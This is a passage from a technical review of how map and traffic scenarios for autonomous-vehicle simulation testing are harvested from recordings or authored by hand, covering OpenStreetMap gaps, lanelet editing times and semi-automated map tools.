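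An RMSE measures the size of a map's errors but does not show which parts of the map are out of place, which also affects the test. If the whole road is displaced by 0.9 metres and all the simulated cars follow the same map, the test does not change. But if only one lane boundary is displaced by that much, a 3.5-metre lane may be just 2.6 metres wide.

A displaced map is a bigger problem when the traffic is recorded. The recording fixes each car's position, so a car that kept to its lane in reality may straddle two lanes in the simulation. Eisemann and Maucher took the road and the traffic from the same drive, partly to avoid such mismatches. Using a single drive also avoids the risk that roadworks change the lanes between drives.

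### Accuracy differs between layers

A scenario can reproduce the road well but the objects on it badly. *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) turned a recorded drive along a 450-metre residential street in Munich into a scenario for the CARLA simulator. It took the road from OpenStreetMap and the parked cars from the recording. The software averaged repeated detections of each car, and a person could then correct the positions by hand.

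They replayed the drive in CARLA and compared 3,144 frames with the originals, labelling each part of the image as road, car or background. Their measure was intersection over union (IoU), where A is the area with a given label in the real image and B is the area with that label in the simulated one:

$$IoU = \frac{\text{area of } A \cap B}{\text{area of } A \cup B}$$

A perfect match scores 1. The road scored 0.847 on average and the cars 0.577. If two identical rectangles match perfectly, sliding one sideways by about 8% of its width lowers the score to 0.847, and sliding it by about 27% lowers the score to 0.577.

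Part of this difference is due to size. The road fills much of the image, so a small error at its edge barely lowers its score, while the same error affects a large share of a distant car. The scores for cars also varied much more from frame to frame. Jannussi and colleagues attribute the lower score for cars to location errors and partly hidden cars. At the T-junction, the road could therefore be accurate enough while the van is misplaced enough to change the result.

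The scenario's appearance also affected the results. Jannussi and colleagues had a simple driving model steer a car along the street using only camera images. With CARLA's normal graphics, the model failed in all three attempts, after about a fifth of the route. It completed all three with images produced by Gaussian splatting, a technique that reconstructs a scene from photographs as many small, coloured blobs. The reconstructed street was otherwise the same, so the change in images explains the different results. Even with the splatted images, 67.3% of the car's recorded positions were outside the intended corridor, by about half a metre on average.

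The tool rebuilds only parked cars, so moving traffic has to come from another source. The test used a single street, with three runs for each kind of image, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would work elsewhere.

### What OpenStreetMap stores and omits

OpenStreetMap (OSM) can supply a road that no test car has visited, but it holds much less detail than a good recording. It contains lines, tags and basic information about turns. Two roads connect if they share a node, and a relation can forbid a particular turn. Leitenstern and colleagues give an accuracy of 5 to 10 metres for standard maps of this kind. For their HD map, they used OSM's tags but not its positions, because OSM does not record the edges of the road.

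OpenStreetMap (OSM) tags can be wrong as well as missing. Even around Garching, where OSM's coverage was good, Leitenstern and colleagues found several stretches of road with missing, wrong or ambiguous tags. *An Open-Source Tool for Reproducible Freeway Network Extraction from OpenStreetMap* (2026) found 20 lane errors in a network where every stretch had a lane count.

*Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructs scenes from dashcam videos, describes a street with two lanes in OpenStreetMap (OSM) and four in the video. Volunteers update OSM continually, so the map may have been correct for a different date. At a junction elsewhere, OSM showed two lines meeting at a node but not the curved slip lane that drivers used to turn, so a simulated car that followed the real kerb appeared to leave the road.

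Most simulators need far more information about a junction than OSM contains. At the T-junction, software has to work out the junction's size, where cars should wait and which lane leads to which. SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, has a tool that converts OSM data automatically. *Topology-Preserving Simplification of OpenStreetMap Network Data for Large-scale Simulation in SUMO* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes what happens when a converter gets these details wrong.

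Roads with a central reservation are a common source of faults. OSM usually stores such a road as two parallel one-way lines, so where two of these roads cross, the lines meet at four points. The converter may then create four small junctions instead of one large one. Simulated cars stop between these junctions and can block each other until nothing moves. Other faults come from mistakes in the map, such as gaps between roads that should connect, or from volunteers representing similar roads in different ways.

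Meng and colleagues avoid many of these problems by removing detail. Their software merges the two lines of a divided road into one and puts a single junction where the simplified roads cross, using a standard template for the junction's lane connections. Merging can disconnect roads or create unnaturally sharp turns, which the software also has to repair.

They say that they put an error-free network ahead of realism. This is reasonable for studying traffic across a whole city, but the network would not help test the left turn at the T-junction, because the path of the turn would come from a template also used at other junctions.

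### Is harvesting easy?

Klikovits and Arcaini's claim is best supported on well-marked motorways. In *Divide and Conquer*, Eisemann and Maucher (2024) extended their earlier method to 286 km of recordings and converted 91.6% of the distance automatically. Processing took about as long as the driving. Most failures came from missing or poorly scanned markings.

But this success depended on OSM, which supplied the number of lanes and the locations of entries and exits. The ramps were simple placeholder curves. The software set aside segments it could not convert and flagged those that did not line up, so that a person could check them. The method also assumes that lane markings lie in a row and point along the road, which Eisemann and Maucher say is true in most places other than crossings. A T-junction is one exception.

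Recording a drive on a dashcam does not guarantee an accurate scenario. Ghosh and colleagues started with 4,375 dashcam videos of drives past roadworks in American cities. Their software reconstructed the car's path, other road users and objects such as cones for 4,244 videos (97%). They then placed each reconstruction on an OpenStreetMap map and replayed the drive in a simulator that scores driving. The real drivers had completed their journeys without incident, so a low score suggested an error in the reconstruction or the map. Only 2,201 scenes, about half of the videos, scored above 90 out of 100.

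The other half are not all faulty. The score penalises hard braking, for example, which may have been necessary at the time. Difficult scenes recorded by a professional test fleet average 85 on the same replay test, below the threshold that Ghosh and colleagues set. A pass shows that the car's path fits the map and the nearby objects, but not that the whole scene is correct. The software could have mislabelled a cone or missed a pedestrian on the pavement without affecting the score.

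Professional recordings need correction too. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) describes a benchmark built from a single ordinary drive by a human. The researchers scored the human's driving on the benchmark and used apparent violations to find and correct errors in the car's positions, the tracks of other road users and the map.

Other checks test only whether a map file is internally consistent. *Geo-Data-Driven HD Map Generation Workflow with Integrated Reference-Free Constraint-Based Verification* (2026) applies three such checks to maps of four German cities. Every boundary point must have a height, no lanelet may lead to itself, and each boundary must contain at least two different points. A map that fails any of these checks is certainly faulty, but a map could pass all three even if every lane were a metre too narrow.

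"Easy" is therefore a fair description of collecting the data, and nearly accurate for the main carriageway of a motorway, but it does not describe producing a valid model of a junction. Klikovits and Arcaini partly acknowledge this. They call working out general map information from sensors "rather complex", and point out that most automated driving systems need lane connections that online maps do not provide.

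### What a recording rarely holds

Better sensors would reduce many of the errors described so far. Some information, however, is missing from even a very accurate recording.

Sensor recordings do not capture drivers' intent. Suppose the oncoming car at the T-junction slowed down as the ego vehicle began to turn. The driver may have been giving way or looking for a parking space. The reason makes no difference if the simulation repeats the drive exactly. But if the ego vehicle waits this time, the recorded path cannot respond to the change, and someone has to decide what the other driver would have done. Short clips make the reason harder to infer because they cut off what the driver was doing beforehand.

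Recordings also miss road users while they are hidden from the sensors. A van that hides an oncoming car from the ego vehicle also hides it from a recording car in the same position. The oncoming car's track starts when it comes into view, so its earlier movements have to be estimated. A pedestrian who stayed behind the van the whole time may not appear at all. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a single forward-facing camera leaves most of a scene unobserved. Filming from above, as Zhang and colleagues did, avoids some of these gaps, but it requires an aircraft and shows little of what the ego vehicle could see.

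Recordings are also unreliable about which traffic rules were in force, particularly at traffic lights. In the Waymo dataset, 71.7% of the traffic-light states are unknown or missing, according to a study that Zhang and colleagues cite. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) also found incorrect states. If the state of a left-turn light is missing, the file alone doesn't show whether a driver who turned had priority or ran a red light. Software can infer the state from the movement of other cars, but only as an estimate. Ghosh and colleagues' scenes contain no traffic-light states. Temporary rules at roadworks cause a similar problem, since cones may direct drivers into a lane that the map assigns to oncoming traffic.

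Finally, a recording rarely includes a summary that makes an archive easy to search. The car's software may have recognised the junction, the van and the oncoming car during the drive, but Klikovits and Arcaini say that such results are usually soon erased.

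## Why does manual editing cost lead authors to leave detail out?

Harvested scenarios get much of their detail from existing data, but a person drawing a scenario has to add every lane. Klikovits and Arcaini argue that authors therefore start with little detail. Their argument comes down to three premises:

1. Each more detailed map level adds many elements that somebody has to draw, label and connect.
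2. Editing time grows with the number of elements.
3. Authors have limited time, so they prefer the easier starting point.

They call the full manual process very time-consuming, but they don't report how many hours it takes and did not survey any scenario authors, so evidence that editing time leads authors to leave detail out has to come from other sources.

The argument also concerns only where an author starts. A person or a program still has to add the lanelets before most simulators can run the test. An author who is short of time can leave that work to a tool or draw a smaller, simpler place in full.

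### Why the number of elements grows

At the T-junction, the most abstract map level has four elements: three roads and the point where they meet. The navigation level has at least twelve lanelets, each with two boundaries. Krajewski and Kim (2024) explain in *DeepAerialMapper* that a person making such a map has to trace every lane boundary as a chain of points and then tag it.

Small features take up a large share of this work. To train their mapping software, Krajewski and Kim labelled 63 aerial photographs of roads in and around Aachen, Germany, by hand. More than half of the points they placed were for lane markings and road symbols, which cover less than 1.5% of the area.

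Map authors also have to add lanelets when a lane boundary changes type, as Sagris (2023) describes in *Semi-automatic generation of Lanelet2 maps for autonomous driving*, a master's thesis from the University of Tartu. Suppose a street has two lanes in the same direction, and the kerb on the right changes to a dashed line at a bus stop. The type of boundary determines which manoeuvres are allowed, so the right-hand lanelet has to end there and a new one has to begin. The old lanelet's left boundary must end at the same point, and the left-hand lane shares that boundary, so the author has to split that lane too. One change at the kerb can therefore add a lanelet to every lane across the street.

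Sagris mapped two areas of Tartu. The area around Lai street has 2.25 km of streets and needed 152 lanelets, or 68 per kilometre. The area around Narva street has 3.49 km of streets, including a roundabout, and needed 495 lanelets, or 142 per kilometre. Per kilometre of street, the Narva area has about 1.7 times as many lanes as the Lai area but about 2.1 times as many lanelets. The roundabout may account for part of the difference. Even so, the first premise looks sound for the step to lanelets.

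New elements also have to fit the existing ones. In *Creating an OpenDRIVE Model of the Campus of the Budapest University*, Barsi, Potó and colleagues (2020) drew each piece of lane separately. When they checked the finished model in a simulator, they found that some lane borders did not meet properly.

### About ten hours for a kilometre of lane

The Tartu laboratory needed Lanelet2 maps for its self-driving car. Sagris divided the work into two stages. In the first, digitising, a person traces driving paths, lane boundaries and markings on aerial photographs and adds the traffic lights and signs. In the second, composing, the person turns these lines into lanelets by drawing boundaries where the road has none, splitting the lanes into sections, and linking each section to its left and right boundaries and its traffic rules.

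Sagris used a spatial database, which can calculate new lines from existing ones, to automate most of the composing, and then corrected the results by hand. The table compares the time this method took with the time for fully manual work, in rounded hours and minutes.

| Task | Lai area, manual | Lai area, semi-automated | Narva area, manual | Narva area, semi-automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving paths | 4:00 | 4:00 | 10:30 | 10:30 |
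| Boundaries and markings | 6:45 | 6:45 | 10:00 | 10:00 |
| Traffic lights and signs | 5:30 | 5:30 | 5:15 | 5:15 |
| **All digitising** | **16:15** | **16:15** | **25:45** | **25:45** |
| Missing boundaries | 3:15 | 1:15 | 8:00 | 1:46 |
| Splitting lanes into sections | 11:15 | 2:31 | 35:00 | 4:05 |
| Assembling lanelets and rules | 10:10 | 2:30 | 33:00 | 4:01 |
| **All composing** | **24:40** | **6:16** | **76:00** | **9:51** |
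| **Total** | **40:55** | **22:31** | **101:45** | **35:36** |
| **Per kilometre of lanes** | **10:55** | **6:01** | **10:15** | **3:35** |

Composing accounts for 60% of the manual work in the Lai area and 75% in the Narva area. The digitised lines correspond roughly to the road level of Klikovits and Arcaini's model, and the lanelets to the navigation level. Most of the manual work in Tartu is therefore in getting from the road level to the navigation level. The true share may be higher, because the driving paths through a junction arguably belong to the navigation level too.

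The semi-automated method reduced total effort by 45% in the Lai area and 65% in the Narva area. Composing effort fell by 75% in Lai and 87% in Narva. Processing took just over a minute for Lai and about six minutes for Narva, so nearly all the remaining composing time went on human checks and corrections. Digitising took as long as before because a person still traced the same lines.

Breggion, Alicandro and colleagues (2026) met a similar bottleneck when they mapped about 10 km of motorway in Naples, with tunnels and interchanges (*High-definition road map generation from mobile mapping data*). Their software detected many of the markings, but they still had to connect the lanes and junctions by hand in an editor. They don't report how many hours this took, but they cite several earlier studies that also found it harder to complete the connections than to detect the individual elements.

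### How far to trust the hours

The manual times in the Tartu table are estimates of how long the work would have taken. Dividing them by the number of elements gives nearly identical rates in both areas: 4 minutes to split off each section, 4 minutes to assemble each lanelet and 15 minutes for each traffic light or sign. Tracing takes just over an hour per kilometre of line in both. Sagris probably multiplied the counts by fixed rates, although the thesis does not describe the calculation.

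If so, the table cannot be used to test the second premise, because the calculation assumes that time grows in proportion to the number of elements. A person might speed up with repetition or slow down at a complicated junction. The method would also partly explain why the figures for the two areas are so close, at 10 to 11 hours per kilometre.

For an earlier thesis from the same laboratory, *Creating High-Definition Vector Maps for Autonomous Driving*, Sepp (2021) mapped a demonstration route in Tallinn with 7.1 km of lanes. The work took 47 hours: 4 to collect data with the car, about 35 to draw the map and 8 to correct it after tests. This is 6.6 hours per kilometre of lanes. Sepp calculated that at this rate one person would need 465 years to map all of Estonia.

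Sepp's map used a simpler format that describes lanes by their centre lines, so nobody had to compose lanelets. Its lower cost is consistent with lanelets being expensive to compose, but the comparison is loose because the two theses cover different streets and Sepp's total includes data collection and corrections.

In *Towards a standardized workflow for creating high-definition maps for highly automated shuttles*, Rehrl, Gröchenig and colleagues (2022) estimated 98 hours of work for a 2 km rural test track in Austria, according to Sagris. This is 49 hours per kilometre of road, compared with 18 in the Lai area and 29 in the Narva area if all the work is manual. The work was also divided differently. Extracting objects from a laser scan took 60 of the 98 hours, even with some automation, and composing the Lanelet2 map took 38.

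Extracting the kerbs took 24 hours, because the software's results needed reworking at intersections. Verges took another 12 hours, since the edge of the road often blended into the grass. The longest task in the composing stage was drawing boundaries that do not exist on the road, which took 12 hours. The Tartu laboratory traced its lines on flat photographs, which Sepp had found faster than drawing in three dimensions.

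In all of these studies, detailed maps take a lot of human time, but the map level that takes the most time varies. On city streets with many lanelets, it is the navigation level. On a country road with awkward edges, measuring the road can take longer than connecting its lanes. The second premise is plausible, but none of these figures shows how editing time changes as one person adds more detail to the same road.

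### Writing the traffic

There is less evidence on how much work it takes to describe what vehicles do, and much of it is opinion. Lou, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, interviewed ten developers and then surveyed 100 people who had worked on an autonomous driving system. In the survey, first released in 2021, 65% of respondents found it cumbersome to build a test case with simulators' toolkits, and 51% rated better tools for constructing complex scenarios as important or very important.

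In their example, a simple cut-in took 258 lines of code in OpenSCENARIO. They attribute this to languages that make the scenario's author spell out low-level details. Such languages can describe almost any situation precisely, but even an ordinary one takes a lot of code.

The line count shows that the format is verbose, but it doesn't measure how many hours an author needs, since much of a new file can come from an old one. The survey is also limited as evidence about industry, because Lou and colleagues received 114 replies to 1,978 invitations, and 54% of the final respondents worked in research institutes.

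Harvesting also involves manual work. In the same survey, 68% of respondents rated tools for labelling recorded data as important or very important, a larger share than for scenario construction tools. Three of the ten interviewees also complained about the time it took to turn recordings into test scenarios by hand. Manual editing effort therefore distinguishes authored scenarios from harvested ones less clearly than Klikovits and Arcaini suggest.

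Newer figures are scarce. *Text2Scenario* includes a comparison with four human experts, but *From Dashcam Videos to Driving Simulations* (2024) gives a more general estimate, suggesting that an experienced engineer could need several hours to code and debug a scenario based on a real crash. The paper's own scripts are about 70 lines long and use Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes. This suggests that a more compact language can save a good deal of typing, although scripting a crash is a different task from scripting a cut-in.

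Recent studies of practitioners have focused on other problems. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), another survey of 100 people, recommends work on test criteria and larger validation frameworks, among other things. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), Song, Nouri and colleagues asked 21 practitioners at one car company to rank their difficulties. The two they considered most critical were how to test end-to-end systems, in which a single learned model does most or all of the driving, and how to tell whether such tests are complete. These findings give no reason to treat writing scenarios as the main obstacle, though they don't show that it has become easy.

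Two of the developers whom Lou and colleagues interviewed said that setting up scenarios on a closed test track often took two weeks to a month. Writing a scenario on a computer takes only a few hours, but an author who needs hundreds of different scenarios could still spend months on them.

### What the T-junction would cost

The Tartu rates give a rough estimate of the manual editing needed for the T-junction. If each of its three arms is 100 metres long and has one lane in each direction, the arms have 0.6 km of lanes in total, and the six paths across the junction add about 0.1 km. The lengths in the table are assumptions, and the rates are implied by Sagris's estimates.

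| Task | Quantity | Rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the driving paths | 0.7 km | 64 min per km | 45 min |
| Trace visible boundaries and markings | 0.9 km | 62 min per km | 56 min |
| Add a give-way sign | 1 | 15 min each | 15 min |
| Draw missing boundaries inside the junction | 0.2 km | 62 min per km | 12 min |
| Split the lanes into sections | 12 | 4 min each | 48 min |
| Assemble the lanelets | 12 | 4 min each | 48 min |
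| **Total** | | | **3 h 44 min** |

An author who stops after the first three tasks has spent just under two hours and has a map at about the road level. Adding the lanelets takes nearly two hours more. Using the average times per kilometre from Tartu instead raises the total to 7 to 8 hours, because the streets there had more signs and traffic lights and much shorter lanelets.

Extra detail quickly adds editing time. A bus stop on one arm changes the kerb twice, where the stop begins and where it ends. If each change splits both lanes, the author has to make four more lanelets. At 8 minutes each, that takes 32 minutes, not counting the time to draw the bus stop itself. An author who doubts that the bus stop matters has a good reason to leave it out.

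None of this includes the van or the oncoming car. They need little work if the author can place them with a few clicks, but giving them custom behaviour could take several more hours.

### A map can serve many scenarios

The cost argument is weakest when many scenarios share a map. If a map takes M hours to make and serves n scenarios, each of which needs s hours of its own, the average cost of a scenario is:

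$$c = \frac{M}{n} + s$$

The earlier ranges for the oncoming car's starting distance and speed and the van's position gave 405 concrete scenarios. All of them can use the same T-junction, so its 3 hours and 44 minutes of map work come to about 33 seconds per scenario. Even an 8-hour map would take little more than a minute per scenario, so s matters much more than M once the map exists.

Maps are often reused. Search-based testing normally uses one map, and the laboratory in Tartu also reused its maps. Sepp reports that by early 2021 the laboratory's car had driven the Tallinn route autonomously 39 times. The 47 hours of work therefore come to about 1.2 hours per drive. Those drives were on real streets, and adding simulated runs would have lowered the average further.

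But reuse helps only while the road stays the same. A developer who wants to know how sharp a bend must be before the van becomes dangerous needs a different road for each bend. Drawing twenty versions from scratch would take about 75 hours at the rates above. Adapting a copy should be quicker, but the author still has to move the boundaries and check that they meet.

Sometimes no existing map includes the kind of place a test needs. Islam, Ansari and colleagues (2025, *A Workflow for Map Creation in Autonomous Vehicle Simulations*) wanted to test automated parking with the open-source ADS Autoware and the simulator AWSIM. The only available map showed a large city without a car park. They generated the surroundings of a university car park from OpenStreetMap, but had to draw the lanes and parking spaces by hand.

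The cost of maps may therefore limit the variety of roads more than the detail of each one. If a detailed map is expensive to make but nearly free to reuse, it makes sense to build a few and run many scenarios on them. This would also fit Klikovits and Arcaini's remark that most scenarios end up in very detailed formats, whatever their source. Their prediction that authors start with an outline applies best when they need a new road.

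### Detail the test does not need

Authors also leave out detail because it would not affect the test. Sepp omitted traffic lights that faced the opposite direction, since the car never drove the route in that direction. Islam and colleagues drew a domed sports hall as a plain rectangular building in their map. The simulated car could still find its parking space, and Islam and colleagues regard real-world precision as unnecessary for this kind of early testing.

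Klikovits and Arcaini also accept this reason. They say that the level of detail should suit the task. For example, if an ODD specifies only the type of road, a scenario at an intermediate level is enough. Practitioners from nine companies described a similar approach in interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The function under test largely determined which scenarios they needed, so they needed different ones for parking and motorway driving.

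A sparse map therefore does not show that its author was saving time, since the author may have had no use for more lanelets. If a tool made lanelets take very little effort to add, authors who had left them out to save time should start adding them, while those who had no use for them should not. Klikovits and Arcaini do not report a comparison of this kind.

Both reasons may apply to the same decision, and an author in a hurry can easily persuade themselves that a feature is irrelevant. In the T-junction scenario, the van hides the oncoming car only because the main road bends. An author might still think it safe to draw the road straight, because the bend lies beyond the point where the ego vehicle turns off.

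## What can semi-automated map tools contribute?

A semi-automated map tool produces part of a road model from data or rules and leaves the rest to a human editor. If software adds the lanelets, an author no longer has to leave them out to save time. But every lanelet needs exact edges, so the software may have to make some up where nobody has measured the road. The tools fall into four groups, based on what the software supplies and what the editor still has to do.

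| Group | What the software supplies | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Converters and editors | A new file format, drawing tools and ready-made junctions | Draws or corrects the road |
| Rule-based completion | Missing lanes, links and signals, from default values and geometric rules | Reviews the result and replaces wrong defaults |
| Extraction followed by checking | Roads or markings found in maps or sensor data | Compares them with photographs or scans and completes the network |
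| Generation | A whole road network, or lane detail for a rough layout | Sets the constraints and decides whether the result is usable |

Many products combine several of these functions. RoadRunner, a commercial road editor from MathWorks, and the CommonRoad Scenario Designer, an open-source toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, both convert maps, fill in missing detail by rule and let people edit the maps.

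### Converting and editing

A map conversion is easiest to trust when the source already describes every lane. RoadRunner can build 3D roads from the HD maps of suppliers such as HERE and TomTom, according to MathWorks' *RoadRunner Scene Builder Add-On*. *CommonRoad Scenario Designer*, by Maierhofer, Klischat and Althoff, describes a tool that reads OpenDRIVE, Lanelet2 and SUMO maps. Both tools take lane widths and links from the source map, so these are about as good as that map.

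Converting a map to another format can still change it. When Maierhofer and colleagues converted a junction to SUMO's format and back, the line markings and the shapes of the lanelets changed slightly. RoadRunner's own HD map format gives a group of lanes without heights a height of zero (MathWorks, *RoadRunner High-Definition Maps*, 2025), so an unmeasured hill looks the same as a flat road.

Map editors save time by providing ready-made parts. The Scenario Designer has adjustable templates for three-way and four-way junctions, with or without signs and lights, and can connect two lanelets automatically. A junction template could remove much of the splitting and assembling from the 3 hours and 44 minutes estimated for the T-junction. Maierhofer and colleagues give examples of finished maps but no timings, so the time saved is unknown.

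Vendors make stronger claims. In *From Vector Maps to Simulation-Ready*, Saberi and Patil describe how the mapping company GeoMate loads its maps into RoadRunner, and say that this significantly reduces engineering work and manual inspection time. One of them works for GeoMate and the other for MathWorks. The claim may be true, but they give no measurements of the hours saved, so for now it is only advertising.

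### Filling in what OpenStreetMap leaves out

Suppose the T-junction's three lines in OpenStreetMap (OSM) have no tags except the type of road. RoadRunner and the Scenario Designer can both turn them into a road with lanes, and the table shows where each detail comes from. The RoadRunner entries follow MathWorks' *Build Roads Using OpenStreetMap Data* and *Create Traffic Signals at Junctions*. The others follow Maierhofer and colleagues and CommonRoad's converter documentation.

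| Detail | RoadRunner | CommonRoad Scenario Designer |
|---|---|---|
| Course of the road | The OSM line | The OSM line, smoothed |
| Number of lanes | One in each direction | A default for the type of road, usually two in total |
| Lane width | 3.5 m by default | 3.5 m by default |
| Paths across the junction | Built by the software where the roads meet | Built by the software from rules about turning |
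| Traffic lights | A template that the user chooses | None without a tag, otherwise a default cycle |
| Signs | Placed by the user | Taken from tags or a database of street photographs |

Only the course of the road comes from the map, where a volunteer drew it as a line. Nobody measured the lane width or the path of the left turn, although both appear in the finished file as exact coordinates.

The CommonRoad Scenario Designer first gives each lane its own line, parallel to the line of the road. At the junction it cuts the roads back until they are 4 metres apart, then joins the lanes across the gap. If OSM tags list the permitted turns for each lane, the software uses them. Otherwise it connects each incoming lane to one outgoing lane and lets the outermost lanes turn left and right. It has detailed rules for junctions of up to four streets. For larger junctions it uses a simpler rule that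 often gives poor results if the streets have several lanes in each direction.

Map tools fill in missing OSM tags with default values, which can differ between tools or be wrong for the road. A stretch of one-way motorway without a lane count gets one lane in RoadRunner but three in the LiDAR and OSM method of Zhao and colleagues. Such gaps are common in OSM over short stretches, according to CommonRoad, so a converted road may gain or lose a lane for a few metres. A primary, secondary or tertiary road without a speed limit tag gets a limit of 100 km/h, even in a town. At the T-junction, that limit would be twice the speed of the oncoming car. Maierhofer and colleagues say that densely populated areas usually have more of the extra tags, so a rural road is likely to contain more defaults.

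OSM has no elevation data for roads, so by default RoadRunner turns a bridge over a road into a crossroads. A paid option can raise the bridge if the file records which road is on top.

Traffic lights depend even more on assumptions. OSM often records only that a junction has lights. The Scenario Designer then puts a light on every approach and applies a default cycle of 100 seconds, with 57 of red, 3 of red and yellow, 37 of green and 3 of yellow. In RoadRunner, the user picks a template and can edit its phases. One template gives left-turning cars a protected phase, in which oncoming traffic has to wait. Using this phase at a junction where turning drivers actually have to give way would remove the conflict that the test is about.

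Another default is the side of the road on which traffic drives. CommonRoad's converter assumes right-hand traffic everywhere. RoadRunner's OSM import defaults to left-hand traffic unless the user changes the setting, but RoadRunner's automatic signals did not support left-hand traffic as of R2024a. In MathWorks' *Auto Signalize support for Left Hand Side driving*, a user calls the manual alternative "extremely tedious and error prone".

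The Scenario Designer can add sign data from Mapillary, a collection of street photographs. Mapillary supplies only the position of each sign, so the software attaches the sign to the nearest lanelet, which may be the wrong one.

According to CommonRoad's documentation, the converter works quite reliably on motorways and other roads without complicated junctions, but a person should review the results before they are used as maps for autonomous vehicles. The Tartu method relied less on guesses because its rules connected lines that a person had already traced.

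### How a default reaches the traffic

Software can also add traffic to a converted map without anyone looking at it. *Scenario Factory 2.0* (Finkeldei, Thees and colleagues, 2025) links the CommonRoad tools into one process that downloads maps, converts them, simulates traffic and picks out interesting situations. With one of the traffic simulators, it produces a 60-second scenario in about 2 seconds.

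In its random mode, the process needs only a road network. It first calculates the capacity κ of each lane that leads into the map, which is the largest number of cars per second that can enter at a steady speed:

$$\kappa = \frac{v_0}{l + s_0 + v_0 T}$$

Here v₀ is the speed limit, l the length of a car, s₀ the gap between stationary cars (2 metres) and T the time gap between moving ones (1.45 seconds). The software then sets the traffic volume to a random share of this capacity and divides the cars at random among the possible routes.

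The simulation uses the speed limits and lanes in the converted map as given, so errors in the conversion change the simulated traffic. With cars 5 metres long, a lane with a 50 km/h limit can take about 1,840 cars an hour. If the converter wrongly sets the limit to 100 km/h, the capacity rises to about 2,120, or 15% more, and cars may enter the map at up to twice the correct speed. A lane that does not exist on the real road would add its own traffic.

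Finkeldei and colleagues demonstrate the process on eight road networks within 400 metres of a point in Garching, near Munich. They chose a scenario with a time to collision of 2.42 seconds, which is the gap between two cars divided by their closing speed. Another tool then reduced this time to 0.17 seconds by changing the tested car's starting speed. Simulating the modified scenario with human driver models gave 0.87 seconds, which the researchers describe as a compromise between realistic and critical.

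An assumed lane width hardly affects these times, though it would matter for two cars passing each other in a narrow street. The demonstration does not include a manual review of the converted maps, so it shows how fast the process can be but not how well the scenarios match the roads in Garching.

### Extracting first and checking afterwards

People can also check the software's results against another source. Miller and Wu (2026), in *An Open-Source Tool for Reproducible Freeway Network Extraction from OpenStreetMap*, measured how long this takes for American freeways. The user of their tool selects a route and its two ends on a map. The tool downloads the surrounding roads from OSM and looks for a continuous path along the freeway, starting with motorway segments that have the right route number and gradually allowing other segments if there is a gap. It then lists where the number of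 lanes changes and where ramps join or leave.

An analyst checks this list by comparing the extracted freeway with OSM to find the tool's mistakes, and by laying the lane changes and ramps over aerial images to find mistakes in OSM itself.

Miller and Wu first tried this on two corridors, Interstate 24 in Nashville and Interstate 35W in Dallas. Recording the ramps by hand from aerial images took about three times as long per mile as extracting them with the tool and checking the results. The comparison covered only ramps, so it does not show how much time the tool saves on lanes.

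They then used the tool on 359.6 miles of freeway in Orange County, California. Processing and checking took about 245 minutes, or 41 seconds per mile, not counting the time to submit jobs and download the results. On two freeways, they also had to steer the path away from express or carpool lanes. They found 20 wrong lane counts, about one every 18 miles. They had to add or delete only three ramps. More often, the point where a listed ramp joined the freeway differed slightly from the aerial image.

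These are good results for a coarse traffic model, which divides a freeway into sections and calculates how traffic flows from one to the next. If each section is 300 metres long, a ramp placed 30 metres off will usually still fall in the right section. But a car at 100 km/h covers 30 metres in 1.1 seconds, and an error of that size is large in a test of whether an ADS merges in time.

The output also contains no lane edges, lane widths or links between individual lanes, so an engineer could not use it to run a lane-keeping test. This missing detail explains most of the difference in speed between Orange County, which took about 25 seconds per kilometre of freeway, and Tartu, where even the semi-automated method took at least three and a half hours per kilometre of lanes. Miller and Wu say that simulations which need lane-level detail often require much more manual correction.

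The error counts include only the mistakes that people noticed, and someone checking a finished list may overlook a ramp that is missing from it. Orange County is a well-mapped urban area, and Miller and Wu do not assume that OSM is as good elsewhere.

### A motorway that people still had to assemble

Better data does not necessarily remove the manual work. For their map of the Naples motorway, Breggion and colleagues collected 3.5 billion laser points and about 12,200 panoramic photographs. They drove at about 40 km/h to get dense measurements, and in the early morning so that little traffic was in the way. From this data they produced an aerial-style image with 4-centimetre pixels, a terrain model with a point every 5 centimetres, and a laser scan sorted into classes such as road surface and guardrail.

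Software did most of this preparation. It also found road markings on open stretches where the paint was intact, but it did worse on worn paint, near guardrails, on complicated ramps and at tunnel entrances. The camera overexposed its images for about 50 metres on either side of a tunnel entrance, which made the markings hard for people to see too.

Breggion and colleagues then drew and connected the lanes by hand in RoadRunner, using the image and terrain model as a background. They ran an open-source checker from ASAM on the OpenDRIVE file and corrected the faults it reported, such as references to lanes that did not exist. They also compared the road's height with the terrain model to find sudden jumps.

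The automation helped most before anyone started drawing the map. Labelling a laser point as road paint does not determine which lane leads to which ramp, and an OpenDRIVE map must specify where each lane leads.

### Generating roads

Extraction cannot supply a road that does not exist or that nobody has mapped. Generators can produce new roads in large numbers, including the many versions of a bend that are slow to draw by hand.

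The simplest approach is to assemble roads from ready-made parts. RoadGen (Yang, Lu and colleagues, *ROADGEN*, 2024) uses eight types of component: straight roads, curves, changes in the number of lanes, forks, T-junctions, crossroads, U-shaped roads and roundabouts. Varying the number of lanes and the markings gives 242 templates. The program picks a rarely used template, attaches it to an open end of the road, and tries another if it would overlap existing pieces. Finally, it removes networks that repeat the same arrangement of components.

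In 24-hour runs, RoadGen produced between 400 and 580 different networks, depending on their size. This was only 3.9% more than random assembly produced, but RoadGen used all 242 templates after an average of 1.2 hours, compared with 7.8 hours for random assembly. RoadRunner could turn 92% to 96% of a sample into 3D scenes, and it failed on U-shaped roads that curved too tightly. The networks have no traffic signs or parked vehicles, and their T-junctions are always right-angled because Yang and colleagues define the component that way.

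RoadGen's components reflect its developers' understanding of real roads, but a generator can also take its values from measurements. In *Road Network Variation Based on HD Map Analysis*, Becker, Geller and Eckstein (2022) used HERE's HD map to analyse 5,131 T-junctions and 1,379 crossroads in Berlin. They measured the angles between roads, junction size, lane width and the curvature of turning paths. Their generator draws random values from distributions of such measurements and writes OpenDRIVE files.

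The user can also link the values to each other. Suppose the main road at the T-junction has to turn through 30 degrees in total, or 0.52 radians, however sharp the bend is. Engineers usually build a bend from a circular arc with a transition curve at each end, where the curvature rises from zero or falls back to it. The total change of direction is then:

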